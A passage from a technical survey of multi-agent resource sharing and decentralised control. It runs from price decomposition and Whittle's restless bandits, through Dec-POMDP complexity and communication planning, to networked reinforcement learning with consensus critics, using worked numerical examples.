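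The error in cost and the error in meeting the limit both shrink roughly as $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. This guarantee covers the average over rounds, since the latest policies may keep oscillating. Each agent can compute this average itself from its own shares of time. In a test with two products competing for warehouse space, the averaged cost after 500 rounds was 49.26, against an optimum of 46.47, and average use exceeded a budget of 10 by about 0.1.

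Agents may also have private limits, such as a cap on battery wear. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (2026) combines a shared capacity limit with one private limit per agent, and gives each private limit its own multiplier. Once the capacity limit only has to hold on average, the problem again splits into one subproblem per agent. The subproblems share only the capacity multiplier, so a private limit need not add to the messages between agents.

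### Ties at the right price

Suppose ten devices each have a new task at every step. With probability one half the task is urgent and offloading it gains 6; otherwise it is routine and offloading it gains 2. The operator allows an average of four offloaded tasks per step. At a price between 2 and 6, the devices send all their urgent tasks, an average of five per step, and above 6 they send none. The optimal price is 6, at which sending an urgent task and keeping it are equally good for a device. The best plan sends an average of four urgent tasks per step, for an average total gain of 24. To do this, every device could send its urgent tasks with probability 0.8, or eight devices could send all of their urgent tasks while the other two send none.

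As with the factory, the price alone does not determine how much the devices use. A best response solves the constrained problem only if it also stays within the limit and, when the price is positive, uses the full amount allowed.

Little information is missing. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than equations, so for each linking limit at most one device needs to randomise, and in one state only. But if the devices are identical, somebody has to tell them which one should randomise. Quotas avoid this, because a device with a quota of 0.4 can find the probability 0.8 by solving its own CMDP, without further messages. Adjusting quotas also works better than it did for single decisions, where two agents could get stuck with 1.5 units each. Each device's best reward is now a concave function of its quota, so the marginal values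 reveal a bad division.

### From an average limit to a limit at every step

In 1988 Whittle studied projects that change state even when nobody works on them, which he called *restless bandits*. At each step a manager must work on exactly $m$ of $n$ projects. Whittle relaxed this to an average of $m$, which allows the problem to be split using a single price. This gives an upper bound on what the manager can achieve, because any policy that respects the limit at every step also respects it on average. As with a single decision, any other non-negative price also gives an upper bound.

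The bound can be very loose for a small group. For example, a single agent may need 2 units to earn anything when only 1 is available per step. If the limit only has to hold on average, the agent can take 2 units every other step and earn an average of 2.5 per step, but it earns nothing if the limit must hold at every step.

Overloads are smaller relative to the cap when many small users share a resource. If 100 devices each use a server with probability 0.2, independently of one another, their average use is 20. They exceed a cap of 20 in about 44% of steps, and the excess averaged over all steps is 1.6 tasks, or 8% of the cap. With 10,000 devices and a cap of 2,000, they exceed the cap more often, in 49% of steps, but the average excess is only 0.8% of the cap. This is because the fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of devices, while the cap grows in proportion to that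 number.

If nobody can turn tasks away, the devices need a safety margin. To keep overload below 1% of steps, 100 devices would each have to cut their use from 0.2 to about 0.12, giving up 40% of the capacity. With 10,000 devices, a cut to 0.19 is enough.

The group can recover more if agents communicate a little at every step. Whittle's remedy was to compute an *index* for each project and work on the $m$ projects with the highest. The index of a state is the price at which the agent is indifferent between using the resource and leaving it alone, taking the future into account. For the ten devices it is 6 or 2, because sending a task now does not affect later tasks. An agent that knows its own model can work out its indices in advance and then has to report only one number per step. The index makes sense only under *indexability*, which requires that if an agent prefers to wait in some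 state at one price, it also prefers to wait there at any higher price.

The table compares four ways of running the example with urgent and routine tasks, first with four slots for ten devices and then with 40 slots for 100 devices. In the last two rows, turning a task away carries no penalty.

| Arrangement | 10 devices, 4 slots | 100 devices, 40 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average only (upper bound) | 24 | 240 |
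| Server sees every index and takes the highest | 23.05 | 239.84 |
| Devices request a slot for every urgent task; server picks at random | 22.57 | 239.75 |
| Devices request slots for urgent tasks with probability 0.8; server turns away the excess | 20.39 | 228.30 |

The policy that is optimal under the average limit does worst, because it requests too few slots in some steps and too many in others. Requesting a slot for every urgent task does almost as well as full reporting and requires one request and one answer per task.

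Later work generalised Whittle's single yes-or-no choice. In a *weakly coupled* problem, agents with separable dynamics and additive rewards may have many actions and share several resources, with limits that hold at every step. Meuleau and colleagues (1998) solved each task's decision process separately and combined the solutions heuristically, for problems with thousands of tasks. Hawkins (2003) developed the Lagrangian version in general form. Ye, Zhu and Zhou (2014) state in *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* that the resulting upper bound is convex in the prices, and that for finite problems a linear program finds the best prices. They also report a comparison by Adelman and Mersereau (2008) with a method that approximates the value of the joint state by a sum of one function per agent. That method gives a tighter bound, but the Lagrangian bound is easier to compute.

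Turning the relaxed solution into an allowed joint action usually takes a rule that suits the application. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* tests one on a model of hospital patient flow with three classes of customers and three pools of servers. When the relaxed policy sends too many customers to a pool, the pool admits its own class first and fills the remaining places at random. For example, if a pool has 20 free servers and the policy sends it 15 customers of its own class and 5 from each of the others, it admits all 15 and a random five of the other ten. The repaired policy had a lower cost than two standard scheduling rules in four of six settings. In the best of these, its cost was 219, compared with 278 for the better of the two rules. In the other two settings, where sending customers to another pool had a low cost and future costs were discounted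 more heavily, it had a higher cost than the simpler rule, for example 254 compared with 232.

### When a large group reaches the bound

Whittle conjectured that his index policy becomes optimal as the numbers of projects and workers grow in proportion. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) proved that the relaxation becomes exact under this growth, meaning that the best reward per project under the strict limit approaches the best under the average limit. In a very large group, the proportion of projects in each state follows an almost deterministic path, and the index policy reaches this best reward if the path settles at the same point wherever it starts. They found an example in which it does not, so the conjecture is false in general, although their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses tiny.

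Later counterexamples are simple and show large losses. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, give one in which exactly half of the processes must use the resource at each step. Ideally, each process alternates between two states and earns 1 at every step, with half the processes always in one state and half in the other. If all the processes start in the same state, the index policy never splits them in half and earns 0.5 per process forever, as do two other policies from the literature.

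Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov avoid this by splitting the group of identical processes in two. They let the largest part whose states already occur in the optimal proportions follow the optimal plan, while a second rule moves the remaining processes between states until they can join. The method reaches the upper bound as the group grows, under a condition that is easy to check. When a single process chooses its actions at random, its starting state must eventually stop affecting its behaviour, it must not fall into a fixed cycle, and it must keep returning to every state that the optimal plan uses. For general resource limits, there must also be an action that uses no resources, and the processes must not be required to use up any resource.

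The main example is a fleet of electric taxis with eight battery levels, from 0 to 7. At each step a taxi works at the airport or in the city centre, or it charges. At most 70% of the fleet can charge at once, and at least 10% must serve the airport. The optimal plan charges taxis at levels 0 to 5 and sends those at level 6 to the centre. At level 7, about a third go to the airport and the rest to the centre. Only the airport minimum binds, and only taxis at level 7 choose at random, as the rule about ties predicts. In simulations that began with every battery empty, the average reward per taxi approached the bound of 0.8911 as the fleet grew.

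How fast the gap closes as the number of devices $N$ grows depends on how small fluctuations near the optimum affect the result. In the example with urgent and routine tasks, ten devices with four slots fall 4.0% short of the bound when the server takes the highest indices, and 100 devices with 40 slots fall only 0.07% short. With five slots for ten devices and 50 for 100, the shortfalls are 8.2% and 2.7%. A hundred devices have 50 urgent tasks per step on average, so urgent tasks almost always fill 40 slots, even when their number fluctuates slightly. With 50 slots, a step with fewer than 50 urgent tasks leaves slots for routine ones, and a surplus at another step does not make up for it. The loss per device then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

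The 50-slot case is *degenerate*. In the usual non-degenerate case, the optimal average policy for a restless bandit randomises in exactly one state. With 40 slots it randomises for urgent tasks, but with 50 it sends every urgent task and no routine ones. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) proves that the gap shrinks exponentially under three conditions: non-degeneracy, a single process that does not cycle and whose long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state, and *local stability*, meaning that a group close to the optimal proportions drifts back to them. It also proves a lower bound on the gap for a large class of problems without local stability, so the need for this condition does not come only from the method of proof.

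*Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result so far for several resources and many actions. Under analogous conditions, its policy has a gap of order $1/N$ per agent. Earlier policies ranked agents by priority, which is awkward when one agent uses a lot of bandwidth and another uses a lot of memory. The new policy instead chooses actions so that the group's reward and average movement depend linearly on the current proportions. Random deviations above and below the optimum then cancel on average, and the remaining gap comes mostly from rounding to whole numbers of agents.

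*Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) drops the non-degeneracy condition and studies convergence in probability, which can be fast even when the average shortfall shrinks slowly. In the 50-slot example, shortfalls above any fixed percentage become exponentially rare as the group grows, but small ones are common enough that the average shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$.

Most of these results assume identical agents. For agents that all differ, Hong and colleagues cite a guarantee of order $1/\sqrt N$ as the best for long-run average reward. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) instead uses a policy that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Hong and colleagues point out that the extension of the paper's guarantee to weakly coupled problems assumes an unproved conjecture that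 the planning horizon need not lengthen as agents are added.

The policies behind these rates also need a lot of communication. They use the current number of agents in each state to set how many take each action, and then assign individual agents to the actions. If a coordinator only broadcast the fractions and let every agent randomise, total use would again fluctuate, as it did for the 100 devices above.

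### Learning the values from experience

The results above mostly assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (El Shar and Jiang, 2023) uses the price decomposition to speed up a learner that has no model. For each subproblem and each price on a fixed list, a subagent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own reward minus the price times its resource use. At each price, the sum of the subagents' estimates, plus the price times the discounted capacity, is an estimated upper bound on the value of each joint action. A main agent runs Q-learning on the whole problem and lowers any estimate that exceeds the smallest of these bounds.

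The subagents help because they need far less experience than the main agent. Three subproblems with three states and two actions each have 216 joint state-action pairs. Suppose the main agent has tried both actions in all three states, but always with all three subproblems in the same state and taking the same action. It has seen only six of the 216 joint pairs, but each subagent has seen all six of its own pairs, which is enough to estimate a bound for every joint pair.

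El Shar and Jiang prove that the version with a table of values converges to the true optimum, not just to the best price-based policy. The proof requires the learner to visit every joint state and action infinitely often, which is impractical for a large group. The deep version replaces the table with neural networks and the cut with a penalty for exceeding the bound. They tested the table version on charging electric vehicles at three spots. They tested the deep version on controlling the stock of ten products, which has $3^{10}$ joint actions, and on matching advertisements to six advertisers. Over five runs each, their methods earned the highest mean reward on all three problems. For vehicle charging, however, the main benefit was steadier learning early on, and by the end of training the advantage over a learner that acts directly on the price-based values was small.

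Robledo, Ayesta and Avrachenkov (2024), in *Deep reinforcement learning for weakly coupled MDP's with continuous actions*, let agents use any amount of the resource up to a maximum. They train one network that takes the price as an input alongside an agent's state and action. For each joint state, they search for the price that gives the lowest upper bound, which is simple because the bound is convex. They then divide the available amount among the agents, for instance by repeatedly giving a small portion to the agent whose estimated value rises fastest. This keeps use at the limit in every step.

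Both methods learn separate values for each subproblem but choose actions centrally, using the joint state. They therefore reduce the need for training experience more than the need for messages when acting.

*Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) studies a method that estimates each agent's model from $n$ samples of every state-action pair, then plans as if the estimates were correct. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of agents, $N$, although the number of joint states grows exponentially. The gap to the optimum has two parts. More samples reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from the planning policy and is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

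## What limited communication costs a team, 1950s to 2026

A price splits a group's problem exactly when the group's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards and only an average limit links the agents. Many teams lack this structure. Their members share one goal, so none has a reason to mislead the others, but this removes little of the difficulty because each member sees only part of the situation and has to act without knowing what the others have seen.

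### One decision each

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* in the 1950s and 1960s for organisations whose members have the same aim but different information. Each member observes something and takes one action, and the payoff depends on all the actions together. In 1962 Radner proved that, under mild technical conditions, decision rules that no member can improve alone are jointly optimal if the payoff is smooth and concave in the joint action and no member's action affects what another observes.

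Suppose two agents use $x_1$ and $x_2$ units of a resource, and the group's payoff is

$$\theta_1x_1-x_1^2+\theta_2x_2-x_2^2-x_1x_2.$$

The last term represents congestion. Each $\theta_i$ is 4 or 8 with equal probability, independently of the other, and only agent $i$ sees it. Each agent does best by using 1 unit when it sees a 4 and 3 units when it sees an 8, for an expected team payoff of 14. If the agents could tell each other what they saw, the expected payoff would be 14.67, a gain of less than 5%. If they could not see even their own values, they would use 2 units each and get 12.

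Without concavity, a pair of rules that neither agent can improve alone may not be the best pair for the team. If the congestion term is $3x_1x_2$, one such pair has both agents following the same rule and yields 9.2, while another has one agent leaving the resource to the other and yields 10.

### An action that is also a signal

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen studied a problem in which one agent's action changes what the next one sees. The first agent observes a number and may shift it. The second has to guess the shifted number from a noisy reading of it. The team's penalty is the square of the second agent's error plus a multiple of the square of the shift, and all the randomness follows bell curves. In Radner's setting, quadratic penalties and bell-curve randomness would make the best rules linear, meaning that each agent's action is a fixed multiple of its observation,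 plus a constant.

Later work often uses a benchmark in which the first number has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a shift of $u$ adds a penalty of $0.04u^2$. The best pair of linear rules gives a total penalty of 0.96, and neither agent can improve on it alone. If the first agent instead moves every positive number to $+5$ and every negative one to $-5$, the second agent can almost always tell which of the two values it is observing, and the total penalty falls to 0.40. Rules with more steps have since reduced it to about 0.17.

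The first agent's shift changes the number and also makes it easier for the second agent to read. A charge for resource use covers only the first kind of effect. When agents can observe the results of each other's actions, the right charge for an action would also have to reflect what the action reveals, which depends on how the others interpret it.

### Why two agents are so much harder to plan for than one

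The standard model of such a team acting over many steps is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It has states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ and a single reward $R(s,a_1,a_2,s')$ for the whole team. After each step, the agents receive separate observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ with probability $O(o_1,o_2\mid s,a_1,a_2,s')$, and neither sees the other's. A local policy maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action. The goal is to find the combination of local policies with the highest expected total reward over a *horizon* of $T$ steps. If the agents' observations at each step together reveal the state, the model is a *Dec-MDP*.

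A single agent that observes its state imperfectly can condense its history into a probability for each state. A team member generally cannot, because its best action also depends on what the others have seen and how they will respond. Its policy therefore has to specify an action for every possible history. With two observations and three actions, an agent has 2,187 possible policies for three steps, about 14 million for four and about $6\times10^{14}$ for five. A planner for two such agents has to consider pairs of these policies.

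Cleverer methods can skip most of these pairs, but there is a limit to how much they can help. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that both models are complete for *nondeterministic exponential time* (NEXP) with only two agents, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A problem is complete for NEXP if it belongs to NEXP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

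The proof turns the puzzle of covering a square board with tiles, so that all neighbouring tiles match, into a team problem. A side length of about a million squares can be written in only 20 binary digits, but a board that size has about a trillion squares. The environment gives each of two agents a random square, and each agent must name a tile for it. If they get the same square, they must name the same tile, and if they get adjacent squares, their tiles must match. The agents cannot confer, so they avoid every penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. Finding out whether a perfect joint policy exists therefore shows whether the board can be tiled.

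The environment cannot store the two squares, because that would take too many states. Instead, it stores one binary digit of each square's position and makes the agents repeat their positions digit by digit. The agents do not know which digit it will check, so they have to repeat all of them truthfully.

Some NEXP problems provably take more than polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, whether or not P equals NP. If some NEXP problems also take more than exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, then so do the hardest Dec-POMDPs. Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximating the optimum is just as hard. Bernstein and colleagues note that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP with an infinite horizon.

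These are worst-case results, and many particular teams face much easier problems. The results still show how much difficulty comes from the lack of messages. If two agents in a Dec-MDP could exchange observations freely at every step, they would both know the state, and their problem would become an ordinary Markov decision process, which is solvable in polynomial time.

### Independent agents with a joint reward

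In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) looked for structure that makes planning easier. In their model, each agent's next local state depends only on its current local state, its own action and outside conditions such as the time of day. Each agent fully observes its own local state but not the others'. If the team's reward also rises whenever any agent's own reward rises, as it does when the team's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, the problem splits into one ordinary Markov decision process per agent.

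Becker and colleagues drop this last condition. Their main example is a pair of planetary rovers that cannot communicate during the day. Each rover has its own area, but either can visit the sites on the border. Two pictures of the same rock may be redundant, so that the second adds little, or complementary, as when a three-dimensional model needs both.

For example, suppose a picture of a border site is worth 10 but a second copy is worth nothing. Each rover has time for only one site, and its alternative is a private site worth 6 to the first rover and 4 to the second. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that each goes to the border, the expected total is

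$$10+4p_1+6p_2-10p_1p_2.$$

If each rover counts its own picture in full, both go to the border and the total is 10. The best plan sends only the second rover, for a total of 16. Sending only the first gives 14, and neither rover can raise that total by changing only its own plan.

Only the reward couples the rovers, through the product $p_1p_2$, as in the congested server of Fox and colleagues. Each probability is linear in that rover's own occupation measure, but the product is not linear in the two measures jointly, so the argument that prices are exact no longer applies.

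Still, the first rover needs to know only $p_2$ about the second. It should go to the border if $p_2$ is below 0.4 and stay away if it is above, so only two of its policies can ever be useful. Becker and colleagues' *coverage set algorithm* uses this idea. For each agent, it finds a set of policies that contains a best response to anything the others might do, then searches the combinations of these policies for the best one. Each border site adds another such probability, so the sets can become large when there are many sites. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) describes the time and memory this takes as the algorithm's main weakness. It also notes that Petrik and Zilberstein later recast the problem as a *bilinear program*, which is linear in each agent's variables when the other agent's are fixed.

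The independence assumptions lower the complexity. An agent's current local state now contains everything useful in its history, so a policy needs one entry per state and step instead of one per history. A computer can then write down and check a joint policy quickly. Finding the best joint policy is still difficult. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) proved in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

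### Planning when to communicate

When communication is possible but penalised, agents can also act separately for a while and then exchange information. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2008) splits the team's problem in this way for agents with independent transitions and observations, as in Becker's model.

1. The agents start out knowing the global state, which consists of all their local states.
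2. A table computed in advance assigns each agent a local behaviour, such as heading for a certain place, and sets the number of steps until the next exchange.
3. Each agent follows its behaviour, using only its own local state.
4. When the time comes, the agents stop, tell each other their local states and pay the cost of communication once.
5. Now that they know the global state again, they look up new behaviours in the table.

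Because everyone knows the global state at each exchange, a planner can treat the team as a single decision-maker that acts only at those moments. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the agents' local goals, $k$ the number of steps until they communicate and $c$ the cost of doing so. The value of state $s$ at time $t$ is then

$$V(s,t)=\max_{g_1,g_2,k}\Big\{R_k(s,g_1,g_2)-c+\sum_{s'}P_k(s'\mid s,g_1,g_2)\,V(s',t+k)\Big\},$$

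where $R_k$ is the expected reward over the $k$ steps and $P_k$ is the probability of ending up in $s'$. Since the agents move independently, $P_k$ is the product of one probability for each of them.

The difficulty of planning depends on which local behaviours the planner may choose. Searching all of them is infeasible even for small problems. With a fixed list of local goals for each agent, planning takes time polynomial in the number of global states. This is practical for two agents with 100 positions each, which have 10,000 joint positions, but five such agents have ten billion. The plan is also optimal only for the given list, since the best joint behaviour may not involve heading for any of those goals.

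The method still works approximately if the agents get in each other's way. If interference can raise the expected cost of reaching a goal by at most $\Delta$, the plan's expected cost is within $2T\Delta$ of that of the best plan of its kind. This bound is useful only for weak interference, because with $T = 10$ steps, a $\Delta$ of half a step's cost already allows a loss equal to the cost of 10 steps.

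Goldman and Zilberstein tested the method on two unreliable machines, one making two types of box and the other making the matching types of cereal. A finished product needs a box and a bag of cereal of the same type. The table shows the average total cost over 1,000 runs of up to ten steps, with each action costing 1.

| Chance of success per step | Free messages at every step | Message cost 0.1: always / planned | Message cost 1: always / planned | Message cost 10: always / planned |
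|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 17.01 | 18.02 / 17.79 | 26.99 / 19.58 | 117.00 / 17.26 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 17.00 | 17.94 / 18.00 | 26.99 / 25.29 | 117.03 / 87.27 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 11.00 | 12.01 / 12.45 | 21.00 / 17.91 | 110.96 / 81.80 |

When the message cost is very low, always communicating does best in two of the three settings. Planning becomes worthwhile as the message cost rises. In the first row, the plan for a message cost of 10 has a total cost of 17.26, and the same plan would have no higher a total at a lower message cost. The 19.58 at a message cost of 1 was therefore probably not the best the method could achieve.

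Goldman and Zilberstein also studied a simpler problem, in which designers fix the local behaviours and only the timing of communication remains to be chosen. Two agents try to meet on a 10 by 10 grid, where each move may fail. They head for a point halfway between them and choose a new meeting point whenever they communicate. Each message is timed as if it were the last. If moves succeed 40% of the time and the agents are five squares apart, they communicate at step 4 when the penalty for a message is 1 and at step 9 when it is 10.

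At a success rate of 20% and a message cost of 1, this schedule used 6.7 messages per run, compared with 31.4 for agents in constant contact. Its cost was 63.8, compared with 62.9 when contact was constant and free, so about four fifths of the messages sent in constant contact made almost no difference. The 63.8 evidently excludes the charge for messages, because otherwise the agents would have met faster than with constant contact. When moves succeeded 80% of the time, a simple rule in which agents communicated on reaching a certain distance from the meeting point did slightly better than the schedule at both higher message costs, but only after that distance was tuned.

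Comparing the runs with messages to the much higher reported cost without any communication, 104.9, exaggerates the benefit of communicating. That figure matches agents that start 18 squares apart. They close at most 0.4 squares per step on average, so even with constant contact they would need at least 45 steps, for a combined cost of 90. The runs with messages must therefore have started closer together or followed different rules.

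*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2021) drops the simplification of treating each message as the last. Its two agents also have separable dynamics and a joint cost, and at every step either agent can make both share their states, which adds a communication cost. The solution uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only what both agents know. Because the coordinator does not see an agent's current state, it gives each agent a rule for what to do in every possible state. This turns the team's problem into that of a single decision-maker with imperfect observations.

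In this solution, agents also learn from silence. If the rule is to report a battery level below 20%, an agent that hears nothing knows that the other's battery is at 20% or more. But an exact solution requires considering a very large number of rules. With ten local states and three actions, each agent has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible rules for choosing an action, and the coordinator has to choose among about 3.5 billion pairs at each step.

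### Learning over a network of local interactions

The methods described so far need a model of the environment. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, Zhang and Lesser (2011) instead let agents learn while exchanging messages with their neighbours. As in Becker's model, transitions and observations are independent, but the team's reward is the sum of rewards for small, overlapping groups of agents.

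One example is a row of four sensors with a target between each pair of neighbours. Tracking a target takes both of the sensors next to it. The outer two targets are worth 50 each and the middle one 60. When the sensors learn independently, the middle two end up tracking the middle target for a reward of 60, which leaves the outer two without partners. If the sensors pair up at the two ends instead, they earn 100.

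In Zhang and Lesser's method, each group $l$ keeps its own estimate $Q_l$ of the value of its members' actions, given their recent observations $h_l$. One member stores it and updates it from the group's own reward:

$$Q_l(h_l,a_l)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_l(h_l,a_l)+\alpha\big[r_l+\gamma\,Q_l(h_l',a_l^*)\big].$$

This is ordinary Q-learning except for $a_l^*$, the group's part of the joint action that maximises the *sum* of all the groups' estimates. A group may therefore learn to accept a lower value for itself when that helps the others.

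The agents find this joint action by passing messages along the network. Each message lists, for every action of the receiver, the best total that the sender's side of the network can achieve. In the row of sensors, the second sensor learns that those to its right can earn 50 without it, or 60 if it joins them on the middle target. If it turns left instead, it earns 50 with the first sensor while those to its right earn their 50, so turning left is worth 100 in total and turning right 60. This method always finds the best joint action if the network has no loops, and usually finds a good one if it does.

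The learned policy is optimal if the joint action is chosen exactly, the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, and the problem has what Zhang and Lesser call *groupwise observability*. This property requires that each group's combined observations reveal the part of the state that no agent controls, such as the positions of the targets. The groups' separate estimates then add up exactly to the value of the whole team's actions. Without it, the sum is an approximation, because observations from elsewhere in the network could contain information a group lacks.

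The experiments used sensors that sometimes miss targets or report false ones, so the condition did not hold. On a network of 15 sensors, the method still outperformed a leading planner for agents that do not communicate, after training for about a hundredth of the planner's computing time. It did so even with a single round of messages per decision. On a grid of 25 sensors, where the planner could not plan even two steps, the method earned nearly twice as much reward as independent learners.

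Zhang and Lesser point out that their sensors communicate while acting and the planner's do not, so the comparison is not like for like. Their sensors exchange messages at every step, so the method suits agents that can reach only their neighbours better than agents that can make contact only occasionally. Later methods also rely on communication between neighbours, but the neighbours average their estimates.

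### When actions decide who can communicate

In these models agents may incur a penalty for sending a message, but their actions don't affect whether the channel works. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) lets the chance of communicating depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so an agent may take extra steps to regain contact. The model's special cases include the Dec-POMDP, the team with free communication, and teams with delayed or penalised messages. Solving it is still NEXP-complete, so the added realism does not make the worst case easier.

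In one test problem, an aircraft and a ship must together pick up a patient and deliver the patient to a hospital. They can share what they have seen only when one is at the patient or the hospital and the other is one square away. With seven steps, the best policy has a value of 3.27 without communication, 6.36 with this limited communication and 6.62 with constant communication. With six steps, all three values are between 3.18 and 3.20, so communication adds at most 0.02.

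Where the agents can communicate also matters. In a problem with two rovers and four sites, two of the sites need both rovers to drill at the same time. Over six steps, the best policy without communication has a value of 18.62. Communication around the sites that need both rovers raises this to 20.06, almost the 20.07 of constant communication, while communication around the other two sites adds nothing. These are small problems with two agents and at most ten steps, and the rescue problem already exceeded the available 16 gigabytes of memory at eight steps.

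## Agents that learn from their neighbours' messages, 2018 to 2026

Zhang and Lesser's sensors have to exchange messages at every step to find a joint action. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods in which each agent chooses its own actions and uses messages mainly to learn. These methods can handle far larger teams than exact planners, but most of their guarantees are only local, meaning that learning ends near a joint policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve, even though a much better one may exist.

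### Averaging estimates of the team's value

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies a team whose agents each see only their own reward but try to maximise the long-run average of the team's mean reward. In its *actor-critic* method, each agent has an actor (a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta_i$) and a critic, which estimates what the joint action $a$ in state $s$ is worth to the whole team. The actor uses these estimates to improve. In the version with a convergence proof, the critic is a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a;\omega_i)=\omega_i^\top\phi(s,a)$.

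At every step, agent $i$ does the following.

1. It computes how far its estimate was off, judging by its own reward:
$$\delta_i=r_i-\mu_i+Q(s',a';\omega_i)-Q(s,a;\omega_i),$$
where $\mu_i$ is its average reward so far.
2. It corrects its critic: $\tilde\omega_i=\omega_i+\beta\,\delta_i\,\phi(s,a)$.
3. It adjusts its policy to make actions that its critic rates above average more likely.
4. It sends $\tilde\omega_i$ to its neighbours and takes a weighted average of their weights and its own, $\omega_i\leftarrow\sum_j c_{ij}\tilde\omega_j$. This is the consensus step.

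The consensus step makes each critic learn the value of the team's reward instead of its own agent's. Because the critics are linear, the average of all the $\delta_i$ is exactly the error a central learner would compute from the mean reward and the average weights. The consensus step keeps every agent's weights close to the average weights, so the effect of each reward spreads through the network although no agent shares its reward.

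Suppose three agents in a row hold the numbers 9, 0 and 0 for the same weight. Under a common rule for choosing the $c_{ij}$, each agent here gives a linked neighbour's number a weight of one third. The numbers become 6, 3 and 0 after one round, 5, 3 and 1 after two, and about 4.3, 3 and 1.7 after three, approaching the average of 3.

The policy update in step 3 uses the *advantage* of the chosen action, which compares it with the agent's usual behaviour while the others' actions $a_{-i}$ stay fixed:

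$$A_i=Q(s,a;\omega_i)-\sum_{b}\pi_i(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b,a_{-i};\omega_i).$$

In the congested-server example, the total gain is 12 with four devices on the server and 10 with five. If a fifth device currently joins half the time, the average is 11, so the advantage of joining is $10 - 11 = -1$. The device learns to stay away, even though it would gain 2 by joining. It needs no quota or price because its objective already includes the harm to the others.

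However, every agent must observe the global state and the joint action at every step. Only the rewards and policies stay private. The messages are short if the critic has few features, and in one test they contained ten numbers. They are much longer if the critic is a neural network. For example, a critic with 24 hidden units whose inputs are the 40 numbers describing the state in another test has 1,009 weights, and neighbours send all of them at every step.

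Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for linear critics. The policy steps must become negligible relative to the critic steps, so that the critics can track the changing policies. If the policies are fixed, all the agents' critic weights converge to the same values. The policies converge to a point where the estimated gradient of the team's reward is zero, which is close to a local optimum if the features represent the team's values well. That point may resemble the plan worth 14 in the two-rover example, which neither rover could improve alone although a plan worth 16 existed.

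The first test had 20 agents with two actions each, giving about a million joint actions. Roughly a fifth of the possible links were active at any time. The agents reached about the same reward as central learners that saw every reward. Both groups used linear critics with few features, so the comparison measures the loss from decentralising the learning. The best joint policy could still earn much more reward than either group did. In the second test, ten agents with neural networks had to reach separate landmarks without colliding. They earned nearly as much reward as the central learners but learned slightly more slowly.

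The proof still holds when links fail at random, provided that the network is connected on average, failures at a given step do not depend on the rewards at that step, and every agent's estimate counts equally on average. The last condition fails if some agents have weaker transmitters. Suppose two agents give each other's estimates a weight of one half whenever a message arrives, but the first agent's messages arrive 90% of the time and the second's only 30%. The shared estimate then gives the first agent's reward three times as much weight as the second's, so the agents agree with each other but pursue the wrong objective.

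*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) presents DG-MAPPO, a method that doesn't require agents to see the global state. Agents relay information about their observations over several hops. Each agent learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message and combines the messages into its own approximation of the global observation. Neighbours also average the parameters of the networks that weight and combine the messages, and the agents learn from the average of their rewards.

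In video-game battles, simulated football and simulated robot control, DG-MAPPO outperformed methods that use global information in training, including MAPPO, a widely used actor-critic method for teams. Some of its advantage may come from better information when acting, because its agents still exchange messages then, while agents trained by the other methods act on local information alone.

### Ignoring distant agents

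Relaying information across a large network takes many rounds of communication, and much of that information may hardly matter to the receiver. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) prove a bound on how much an agent loses by ignoring agents more than $\kappa$ hops away.

In their model, an agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. In the basic version, each agent's reward, between 0 and $\bar r$, depends only on its own state and action, and its policy uses only its own state. The agents together maximise the average of their discounted rewards. One example is an epidemic, in which a person's chance of infection depends on how many neighbours are infected.

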